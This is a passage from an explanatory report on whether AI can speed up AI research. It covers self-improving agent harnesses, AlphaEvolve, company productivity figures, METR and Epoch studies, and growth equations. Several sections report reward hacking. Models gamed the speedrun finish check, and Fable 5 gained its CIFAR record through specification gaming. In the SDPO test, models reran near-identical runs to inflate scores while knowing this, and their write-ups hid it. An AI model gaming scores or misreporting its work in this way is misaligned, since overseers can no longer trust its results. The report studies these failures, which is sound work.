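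The second term is the "RSI tax", where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement. It includes updates that the agent tried and then rejected.

The team compared three elaborate methods with a very simple one. After every four tasks, the simple method shows the model its recent failures and has it revise a note of at most 2,048 tokens, which it then reads before each new task. It never tests whether the new note is better than the old one. Averaging the team's accuracy figures and adding up the tokens gives:

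| Method | Average accuracy | Total tokens | Share of self-improvement cost spent on verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 54.5% | 0.93 billion | – |
| Simple note | 59.2% | 0.95 billion | 0% |
| Meta-Harness (rewrites the harness) | 57.1% | 2.55 billion | 74.8% |
| EvoSkill (builds a set of skills) | 55.4% | 3.04 billion | 78.1% |
| RRSI (rewrites the harness) | 54.9% | 2.73 billion | 93.6% |

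The simple note matched or beat the elaborate methods in every setting and used 66% to 71% fewer tokens on average. Verification uses so many tokens because each check means rerunning an agent on old tasks, often for several candidates. With DeepSeek on the terminal tasks, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to re-score versions it already had and 182 million on the tasks themselves.

The verification figures of 75% to 94% are shares of the self-improvement cost, not of the agent's total cost. For RRSI, verification is about 61% of the total. Between 24% and 53% of the self-improvement cost of the three elaborate methods went to versions or skills that no later task used.

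The accuracy figures are less certain than the token counts. Across all four settings, agents solved 225 of 388 tasks with the simple note and 217 with Meta-Harness. Another run could reverse that order but would be very unlikely to close the gap in tokens. In the same DeepSeek terminal test, the agent with Meta-Harness solved seven more tasks than an agent that learned nothing, using about 82 million extra tokens per additional task. With the simple note, it solved eight more, using about 3.6 million extra tokens per additional task.

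These task streams were short, which put the elaborate methods at a disadvantage. A company can pay for a better harness once and then use it on millions of tasks, so an expensive search like the one at Weco may still be worthwhile. The results count more strongly against agents that redesign themselves every few tasks. Such agents could save money by checking fewer candidates, but they would then have weaker evidence for each change they accept.

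### The limits of a fixed model

In all of these systems the model's weights stay the same, so changes to the harness can only make better use of what the model can already do. Suppose an agent fails 40 of 100 tasks, 25 because it loses track of files or runs out of budget, and 15 because the model cannot work out the answer even when it has everything it needs. A perfect harness would fix only the first 25. As the loop removes the easy failures, fewer remain for the next rewrite to fix.

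ELITE, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine search in quite different ways but finished within three points of each other. At Weco, the main run and the two sides of the ignition test ended within 0.004 of each other. A shared ceiling is a likely explanation, though it could come from the benchmark as well as from the model. It could also help explain the ignition result, because a better improver can do little better than a weaker one when every search stops at the same level.

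Gains from a better harness can still be large, even if they have a limit. When Srikanth and colleagues tried the harnesses with other models, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 on ALE-Bench with the final harness, while the much more expensive Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 with the starting harness. On MLE-Bench, however, the final harness made no clear difference to Fable 5's performance.

To get past the ceiling, a loop has to change the model as well. Fan and colleagues' weight edits did this on a small scale. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has contributed indirectly by speeding up part of the training of Gemini, the model it runs on.

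## How much AI speeds up work inside AI companies

AI now helps companies build their next models by improving specific parts of the systems used to train them, where the gains are fairly easy to measure, and by taking over some of the staff's work, where the gains are much harder to measure.

### Improvements to training and chips

AlphaEvolve searches an archive of scored versions, much like the Darwin Gödel Machine, but it rewrites other programs instead of itself. Engineers supply a program and an automatic way of scoring it (Google DeepMind, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). A fast Gemini model proposes a wide range of changes, and a slower, stronger one adds more considered suggestions.

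One of these programs was a kernel that multiplies large matrices during Gemini's training. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split the multiplication into smaller pieces, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The kernel must therefore have taken only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that.

A 1% saving is worth a lot of money at Google's scale, but it does little to speed up the loop. If a company used the time saved to train a 10-billion-parameter model on 1% more text, starting from 500 billion tokens, the model's loss would fall by about 0.0004 under the refitted scaling law. That is far too little to make AlphaEvolve noticeably better at finding the next saving.

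AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing power worldwide. It removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in an upcoming version of the TPU, Google's own AI chip. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), engineers were regularly using the system to design TPUs by 2026. In two days it found better rules for deciding what to discard from a chip's short-term memory, a job that had taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models, probably because Klarna's engineers had left more room for improvement than Google's had.

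These results are reliable because a program can time a kernel and check that its output is correct, but most of the work of building a model cannot be scored this way.

### What the companies report

Anthropic published figures on its own staff's work in June 2026, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) followed in September. Google gave one headline figure in April, in Google's *Cloud Next ‘26* (2026). The companies measure quite different things:

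| Company and date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026 | More than 80% | Share of the lines of code merged into its codebase that it can attribute to Claude |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times | Code merged per day by the typical engineer, compared with 2024 |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 4 times | Median estimate by 130 research staff of their output with Claude Mythos Preview, compared with no AI |
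| Anthropic, April 2026 | 64% | Share of 129 selected moments in which Claude suggested a better next step than the researcher had taken |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | 3.1 | Eight-hour days of agent running time per day of human work |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | More than $600 | Daily cost of the median researcher's agent use, at the prices outside customers pay |
| Google, April 2026 | 75% | Share of new code that AI generated and engineers approved |

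The share of code written by AI is one of the least useful measures of how much AI speeds up work, because it cannot exceed 100% and doesn't measure whether the company gets more done. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports that Google's share rose from 25% in 2024 to 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% the next spring. *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* (Fraga, October 2026) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, now considers the measure much less relevant. Google tracks productivity and quality instead. It has also said that agents and engineers together completed one complex code migration six times faster than engineers alone could have a year earlier, but a company is likely to announce its best example.

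Claude probably writes more than the 80% of merged code that Anthropic reports. If the typical engineer merges 8 times as much code as in 2024, the remaining 20% comes to 1.6 times the engineer's 2024 output, but few engineers are typing more than they used to. Anthropic says that its system for attributing code has gaps, and that the remaining 20% includes code generated by ordinary software.

The eightfold rise is also less precise than it looks, because Anthropic gives two baselines for it. The main text compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2024, while the introduction uses 2021–2025, even though output had already started to climb in 2025. Anthropic calls the figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures lines of code, not their value.

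Anthropic tested Claude's research judgement, which may be the hardest part of research to automate. It took real sessions in which a researcher had gone off course, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then chose between Claude's suggestion and the researcher's. It chose Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time in November 2025 and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time five months later.

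The comparison favours the model because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. At those two rates, Claude would have the better suggestion more than half the time only if researchers chose badly in more than two-thirds of all moments. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence because every model was given the same test, and it suggests that Claude is becoming useful as a second opinion.

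OpenAI's figures mostly describe how much its staff use agents. The company says it has reached its goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The 3.1 agent-workdays measure running time, so an agent that works for eight hours and produces nothing useful still adds a full agent-workday. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026), published in Fortune, mistakenly described them as days of "research output". The figure does show how quickly habits have changed, because before June total agent running time was still below total human working time. Use is also very uneven, with researchers at the 90th percentile using more than $7,000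 worth of tokens a day, over ten times as much as the median.

Other OpenAI data give a better idea of what the agents accomplish. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, though the company's computing power had also grown. Agents have become good at fixing problems with research infrastructure, and one team has stopped holding office hours for this. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

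### From faster coding to faster research

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and agents can do 60 days' worth of the work 10 times as fast. Those 60 days shrink to 6, but the other 40 stay the same, so the whole project takes 46 days, about 2.2 times as fast as before.

This is an example of Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much a program gains when part of it runs faster:

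overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. With p = 0.6 and s = 10, the speedup is 1/(0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2. If the agents worked instantly, the project would still take 40 days and the speedup would be only 2.5. Getting agents to do more kinds of work helps much more than making them faster. If they could do 90 days' worth of the work at the same tenfold speed, the project would take 19 days, a speedup of 5.3.

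The law assumes that the remaining work stays the same, but AI can add to it. If the staff in the first example spent 10 extra days checking the agents' code, the project would take 56 days and the speedup would fall to 1.8. Anthropic has had this problem with code review. It also says its staff now come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

Coding is only one part of AI research. OpenAI sorts its agents' work into six categories defined by the research group Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing the results and communicating them. In January 2026 the agents mostly wrote code. By August they were also doing much more experiment monitoring and technical troubleshooting, which raises p. People still made the main decisions about what to pursue.

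Anthropic argues that progress can speed up greatly even if AI never becomes good at those decisions, because big new ideas arrive years apart and most of the work in between is scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. This argument has some merit, since a team that can test ten ideas with little effort has less need to pick the best one in advance. But each test still uses computing power, so a team that can run only one large experiment a week has to choose it well, however quickly its agents write the code.

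### Studies of developers' productivity

To find out how much AI helps, researchers need to know how the same people would have done without it. The best-known attempt to measure this is a randomised trial that METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

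AI tools have improved so much since the trial that its measure of their usefulness is now mainly of historical interest. But its finding about self-reports is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of how much AI speeds up their work.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that with AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so these results alone do not establish that AI helped.

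The true gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. If AI saves 5% of the time on 60 tasks and 50% on another 40 of the same length, it saves 23% overall. But if the developers hold back those 40, the trial would measure a saving of only 5%.

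METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to take part. Some developers had trouble recording their time because they worked on something else while an agent was running. METR concludes that AI was probably helping developers more by early 2026 than a year before, but that the trial gives only very weak evidence of how much. Some of this bias was already present in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI.

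METR (2026) also studied records of seven of its own technical staff working with Claude Code in January 2026. It estimated that Claude Code made the tasks they used it for about 1.5 to 13 times faster. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the real speedup, because people don't use an agent for everything and wouldn't have done all the same tasks without one. Epoch AI similarly says of its own estimates of engineers' work that, without AI, the engineers would have built less or built something different.

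For example, suppose a researcher works eight hours. AI makes six hours of core work 1.5 times as productive, so the researcher gets through what used to take nine hours. In the other two hours, the researcher has agents build a set of interactive charts that would have taken 20 hours by hand but are worth only about as much as one hour of core work:

- Speed: (9 + 20) / 8 = 3.6 times
- Value: (9 + 1) / 8 = 1.25 times

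Both figures are correct, but only the second indicates how much more the researcher contributes.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked how much AI increased the speed and value of their work. The median answer for speed was 3 times. METR asked three questions about value, such as how long it would have taken without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, although METR had expected two of the questions to give about the same answer.

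Even these answers may be too high. METR examined the seven people who had given at least two value estimates of 10 times or more. It could see the public output of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported lower gains than any other group in the survey, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Looking back to March 2025, the median respondent estimated an uplift in value of 1.3 times. The trial in which AI slowed developers down was running at that time, although it covered different people and a narrower kind of work. The sample was also far from random, since only about 2% of people replied to METR's emails.

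Anthropic's fourfold estimate is closer to METR's speed figure than to its value figures, because it measures output. Anthropic asked its staff to consider only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should remove some of the low-value extras. But METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys still think of the tasks they now do with AI, and Anthropic accepts that the real uplift was probably somewhat lower than fourfold. Anthropic's staff may well gain more than METR's respondents, since Mythos Preview was stronger than the tools most people had, but no controlled study has tested this. None of these studies covers the models released since the spring of 2026.

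### Better measures

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has taken over AI research and what follows from it. They don't expect any single metric to be enough. Four of the metrics would help with the gaps in the companies' figures:

- *Researchers' time.* Software would record how staff divide their days between activities such as coding, planning and checking AI's work. This would help to estimate p in Amdahl's law, and would show whether checking was taking up the time saved.
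- *Compute efficiency.* Companies would report how much less computing power they need each year to reach the same level of performance. For training, this tracks algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability.
- *Capital share.* This is spending on computing power as a percentage of all research spending. It should rise as machines replace staff, but it would also rise if chips became more expensive.
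- *Defects.* Companies would track how often AI-produced code and analyses turn out to be faulty, grouped by how closely people had checked them.

Compute efficiency comes closest to measuring progress, but it also improves when a company hires more researchers or buys more chips for experiments, so analysts would also need figures for staff and computing power to estimate AI's contribution. Companies may not want to publish these, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some of the data confidentially and release industry-wide totals. They also want companies to compare safety teams with other teams, because AI may speed up work on new capabilities more than safety work.

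METR recommends that AI companies ask managers how much more valuable their employees' work has become, instead of relying on the employees' own estimates. Respondents to METR's survey said they would give up a median of 29% of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month, but nobody had to act on the answer. To get more honest answers in a future version, METR would like to ask what payment people would accept to lose their tools for a month, and then take the tools away from some of them.

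## Tests of whether AI can do AI research

Company productivity figures describe people and agents working together, so they can't show how much research AI could do by itself. To test this, researchers give an agent a whole piece of AI research to do and compare its result with what people achieved. A program scores every attempt at a closed task, often within minutes, while an expert has to read and judge the answer to an open question. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that most tests so far have used closed tasks.

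### Making training code faster

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

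A 52-fold speedup was possible only because about 98% of the starting code's running time was avoidable. By contrast, when AlphaEvolve worked on Gemini's training code, which Google's engineers had already tuned, it cut training time by 1%. Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold figure as a real-world speedup and puts more weight on the comparison between models. The comparison with people covers less than a day's work, so it doesn't show how far a researcher would get in a week.

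Agents have also done well on other closed tasks. CORE-Bench measures whether they can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. In 2024, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time. Fifteen months later, according to Anthropic, they had nearly mastered the benchmark. PostTrainBench gives an agent a partly trained model, one graphics chip and one skill to improve. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained a small Gemma model to score 89% on a test of using software tools, compared with 67% for Google's own finished version. However, the agent had to prepare its model for only that test, while Google's version had to be good at many things.

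### The nanoGPT speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight chips of a specified type. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 38 contributors set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2. Gains are much harder to find here than in Anthropic's test because so many people have already worked on the code.

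Some of the human ideas have spread beyond the contest. Muon is an optimiser, the rule that turns the slopes of the loss into changes to the weights. It cut the training time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, and companies have since used it to train much larger models, including the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. AI systems' early contributions were smaller and more routine. One replaced slow loops with faster library calls and saved about 1.2%, and another merged two operations on the chip and saved about 0.9%.

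In July 2026, METR used the contest to estimate how much human work an agent can replace. Its measure, the expenditure horizon, is the budget at which an agent and a person would make equal progress. The agent would make more progress on a smaller budget, and the person would make more on a larger one.

METR first had to estimate what human progress costs. Two leading contributors said that six of their records, which together saved 9.8% of the training time, had taken about 140 hours. Using this and an AI model's estimates for the other records, METR estimated that each 1% saved took roughly 16 hours of work, or $2,500. It then gave six AI models a record set in March 2026 as a starting point and let each spend up to $10,000, including on experiments, over five days.

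GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found nothing that held up when METR reran their code. GPT-5.5 saved about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. At METR's rate, a person with the full $10,000 would have saved about 4%. The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Assumed human cost of saving 1% | Horizon of GPT-5.5 | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $160 | $120 |
| $2,500 | $2,300 | $3,300 |
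| $10,000 | $9,400 | $14,400 |

METR thinks it probably underestimated the cost of the human work because it left out the time contributors spent reading and thinking between records, so the true horizons may be longer. METR tested agents working without people, and a person using an agent might do better than either could alone.

The speedrun's maintainer judged about 70% of the agents' ideas good enough to accept, and especially liked a faster way of loading data that GPT-5.5 had found. But the maintainer described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought they would be less useful for other models. Some changes only exploited how the finish was measured, for example by stopping training at the first check that reached the target loss.

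Some results suggest that agents can find deeper improvements. The company Prime Intellect runs them on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of seconds. Faster code doesn't improve the score there, so the winning changes are mostly to the optimiser. According to Kirgis and colleagues, a large search by the company's agents beat its human baseline. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar contest in image recognition, in which Claude Fable 5 beat the record by 7.6% with a new technique. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not beat the record. However, much of Fable 5's apparent gain came from specification gaming (also called reward hacking), and people had not competed very hard in that contest.

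### The apple-picking model

Running an agent ten times won't give ten times the gain, even if it beats a person on a budget of $1,000. The economist Tom Cunningham explains why with a model in which possible improvements are apples on a tree. Agents pick faster than people but can't reach as high. Once one agent has cleared the low branches, a second copy finds little left to pick.

Suppose the improvements within an agent's reach are worth 1.5% in total, and each dollar finds the same small share of whatever remains. After x dollars of spending:

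agent's gain = 1.5% × (1 − e^(−x/1,000))

person's gain = 1% × x/2,500

With $1,000, the agent gains 0.95% and the person 0.4%. Their gains are equal at about $3,650. With $10,000, the agent gains 1.5% and the person 4%. The company gains the most, about 4.6%, by spending about $1,300 of the $10,000 on the agent and the rest on people. Beyond about $1,300, each extra dollar brings more progress when spent on a person.

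Under the model, an agent's score depends on whether another agent has already worked on the same code. Code that only people have improved still has some easy improvements left, because people don't have time to try every small change. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left an agent running for two days on his own training program. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the training time by about 11%. Karpathy had missed all of them, but he did not consider them groundbreaking research.

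METR's measurements fit the equation only roughly. Older AI models hit a ceiling early, as the equation predicts. Newer ones hit no sharp limit, and each doubling of spending kept adding a similar gain well into the thousands of dollars. They still fell behind people, whose gains roughly double when spending doubles.

The simple version of the model also ignores how people and agents help each other. When a person invents something like Muon, it gives agents new settings to tune, which makes more easy improvements available. A better AI model can also find harder improvements. Each release might therefore bring a short burst of progress, and frequent releases could merge the bursts into a smooth trend. If agents' returns stop diminishing faster than people's, the two curves may never cross again. METR notes that if this happened across all frontier AI research, it would count as automated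 AI research by many definitions.

### Problems that need a new method

A task can have a clear score and still leave the agent to find its own approach. In April 2026, Anthropic published a test of this kind on a problem in AI safety. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are, so researchers study whether a weak model can train a strong one. The result falls between a floor, which is how well the weak model does by itself, and a ceiling, which is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers:

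share of the gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a result of 70% would recover half the gap. Two researchers working for about a week recovered 23% of the gap, and a team of Claude agents recovered 97%. The agents proposed their own hypotheses, ran experiments and shared findings. They worked for a total of 800 hours, and their computing power cost about $18,000, or $22.50 per agent-hour.

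This is the strongest published result for agents on a research problem, but the method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. That is a serious weakness, because the agents may have found something that suited the small test models better than the general problem. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents worked about ten times as many hours as two people would in a normal week, although the agents' hours were much cheaper.

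Epoch AI set a harder standard, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method already published by human researchers. SDPO trains a model on lessons from its own mistakes. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing training method and asked each to invent a better one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access, and each had 3,000 hours of computing time on graphics chips.

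By a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also slowed training. When Epoch compared the methods after similar training times and excluded gains made outside the task's rules, the figure fell to 15%. Sol seems to have achieved even that by copying earlier methods. Fable 5 reached 2%, which is effectively no improvement. Its result may be a poor measure of the best AI available, because Kirgis and colleagues report that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research.

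Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs. If the scores of identical runs vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above the average with no change in method. The models wrote in their reasoning that the reruns would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and Sol's left them out, so a company using such agents would have to check every result.

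Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the paper's method, though it never mentioned the method by name. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several bad experiments. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the paper. None of these models matched the original result, so the agents had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as thinking of one.

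The gap between 97% in Anthropic's test and 15% in Epoch's is partly due to their different standards. Anthropic's agents had to beat a week's work by two people, while Epoch's had to match a finished method that improved on an already strong one. Epoch's standard is closer to what an AI company needs, since the company's researchers also start from strong methods. But SDPO is only one method, and agents might do better or worse on another.

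*ResearchGym* (2026), an earlier benchmark that covered a few more papers, gives an agent the data and code from a published paper but withholds the paper's method. An agent running on GPT-5, which is now more than a year old, beat the existing methods in only 1 of 15 attempts. But in one run it did better than the paper's own solution, so its main problem was unreliability.

### Open questions judged by experts

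Some developers have tested AI-written papers by submitting them to conferences. In 2025, Sakana AI submitted three papers by its AI Scientist system to a workshop, and one scored above the threshold for acceptance. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to produce papers with a team of six AI agents. Three failed while the agents were building or evaluating the idea. A new venue for AI-written research accepted the paper from the fourth.

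A paper's acceptance at a conference is weak evidence that the research is good. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees. The results suggest that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated. Developers can also submit many papers and announce only the ones that were accepted.

Kirgis and colleagues designed a better test, which they call a shadow evaluation. They found two research teams with papers they hadn't yet published, and gave each team's main question to an agent. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and an author who had spent months on the question graded the agent's paper. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables is receiving a new kind of data.

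The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for experiments. The authors gave the agents' papers scores of 2 and 1 on NeurIPS's six-point scale, where 1 is a strong rejection.

The agents did all of the engineering, except that the team repaired one fault in the harness. They fixed crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and checks, and reviewed the literature well enough to impress both authors. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The agents' first ideas were also good, and resembled the authors' own early approaches.

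The agents then tested these ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and dropped them when the results were poor. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on one method after 5 hours. The other agent rejected six approaches within its first 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist.

Each agent could also send its drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of looking for a new approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They reported their negative results honestly, and Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking.

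The harness may explain some of the failures. It crashed 14 times in one run and 5 in the other, and the agent lost part of its working memory each time. But when the team repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, most of the same problems occurred. Sol also spent its entire $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying ideas, leaving little for testing the best one properly.

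The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. The instructions required a paper, so an agent couldn't simply report that it had failed. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. These biases could matter in a close case, but here the AI reviewer found many of the same faults as the authors.

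Epoch AI has also tested models on its own work, which is research about AI. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Epoch graded the results by the standard it expects of its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

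Epoch examined whether AI could automate its work and concluded "not yet". Epoch researcher Anson Ho had earlier tried to hand some of his own tasks to AI. It failed all of them, but Ho forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

### Research taste

Researchers use the word "taste" for the ability to judge which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. The agents in the shadow evaluations gave up on promising ideas too early, then kept working on poor ones despite repeated criticism. Both mistakes come from misjudging how much a result proves. If a small experiment has only a 30% chance of showing that a good idea is right, an agent that drops every idea after one failed experiment will throw away 70% of its good ones.

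A quick and reliable score makes this kind of judgement less necessary. A run of the nanoGPT speedrun takes less than two minutes, so an agent can make hundreds of bad guesses without losing much time, and GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants. On an open question, each experiment may take hours, and the agent has to decide for itself whether the result is interesting, whether the test was fair and what to try next. Mistakes take longer to notice and waste more time.

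Anthropic suggests that taste may be another skill that AI lacks at first and later acquires, as happened with explaining jokes. Claude's progress at suggesting next steps in research sessions gives this some support. But each suggestion covered a single step, while the shadow evaluations required good decisions over several days.

Training an AI to have research taste would require a verifier that can recognise good research. The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations may be a start, because they raised many of the same objections as the human experts. However, they ranked these objections poorly, listing fatal flaws beside minor ones. Both papers deserved rejection, so Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the AI reviewers recognise quality or reject everything. Human reviewers' decisions would also be a noisy guide, because the NeurIPS committees often disagreed.

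Cost alone probably wouldn't prevent such training. If it took 10,000 attempts at $3,000 each, the bill would be $30 million plus the cost of experiments, which a leading AI company could afford. Rewarding good research is harder, because a model trained on an unreliable reviewer's judgments might only get better at making weak research look good.

### Small samples and fast-moving models

The evidence that agents lack taste comes from a handful of projects, and newer models have replaced most of the models they tested. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that, in METR's tests, these abilities are also getting harder to measure. In the speedrun, METR found no real gains from GPT-5 but clear ones from GPT-5.5. Owen and Bye note that new frontier models came out after Epoch built its SDPO test but before it finished the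 write-up. When a test takes months to run and publish, the model tested can easily be out of date by the time the results appear.

The experiments are also small by the standards of AI companies. OpenRSI, an early-stage project, plans to let agents improve real training recipes and to compare the results with the human-written originals. One planned pre-training test would use 18,432 chip-hours per run, about six times what Epoch gave each model. Larger tests could show whether agents' improvements still work at scale, which was the weak point of Anthropic's supervision result.

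Researchers also disagree about how much taste AI progress requires. *Automating AI Research* (2026), published in Import AI, the newsletter of Anthropic's Jack Clark, argues that AI can already automate coding, a major part of AI research, and so speeds up everyone who does the rest. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two members of the shadow-evaluation team, accept that progress on narrow, scorable goals such as efficiency will be fast, but they doubt that it can add up to broad self-improvement.

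A list of the tasks involved in AI research would help show whether AI can do it. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers a first version with more than sixty tasks. It rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. The ratings are subjective, but repeating them could show whether automation is spreading to tasks such as choosing which experiment to run, or only increasing in tasks that benchmarks already cover. Future AI systems might not need to do some of the tasks, such as writing memos for one another.

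## The argument for rapid gains and its equations

Suppose AI systems eventually learn to do all of AI research, including the open-ended parts that they still do badly. Progress would probably jump, because a company could run far more AI researchers than it could hire people. It is less clear that progress would then keep getting faster, since the easy ideas would run out sooner.

The argument that it would keep getting faster has three premises:

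1. AI systems can do the work of AI research.
2. That research makes AI systems better at research, or makes them cheaper to run, so that the same chips can run more of them.
3. Each improvement adds more to the supply of research than to the difficulty of finding the next improvement.

If all three hold, AI progress keeps speeding up even when nobody adds people or chips.

Good's argument has the first two premises but lacks the third. For example, a machine with an ability of 100 might take a year to design one with an ability of 110, which takes a year to design one with 115, which takes a year to design one with 117.5. If the gains keep halving each year, every machine designs a better one, as Good expected, but no machine ever reaches 120.

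Cunningham and colleagues point out that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. But AI might help design its successors, which tractors can't do, so we can use the history of these industries to estimate how quickly ideas get harder to find, but not how much AI would add to the search.

### Growth faster than exponential

The simplest model of the loop makes the speed of progress depend on the level already reached:

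dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, which rises as training needs less compute, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. The constant k sets the overall pace. The growth exponent p, which is unrelated to the p in Amdahl's law, sets how strongly past gains affect the present speed.

When A doubles, progress becomes 2^p times as fast, but the next doubling has twice as far to go. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the exponent makes an enormous difference to the time needed for ten:

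| p | Type of growth | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | 2 times | 511 years |
| 0.5 | Quadratic | 1.41 times | 37 years |
| 1 | Exponential | The same | 5 years |
| 1.5 | Hyperbolic | 0.71 times | 20 months |
| 2 | Hyperbolic | 0.5 times | 12 months |

When p is above 1, the doubling time of A shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. On a graph, A climbs without limit as it nears a vertical line at a particular date. Mathematicians call this point a singularity.

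Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without having a singularity. An example is:

dA/dt = A ln A

If A starts at 2, it reaches about 7 after one unit of time, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 quadrillion after four. It eventually grows faster than any exponential, but it remains finite at all times. An equation with A^p cannot produce this kind of growth, so a model that uses one will predict a singularity whenever growth is faster than exponential. That prediction comes partly from the choice of equation.

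### Deriving the exponent

The value of p depends on two opposing effects. An equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, to describe productivity in a whole economy, includes both:

dA/dt = cL^λ A^(1 − β)

- L is the amount of research labour, and c is a constant.
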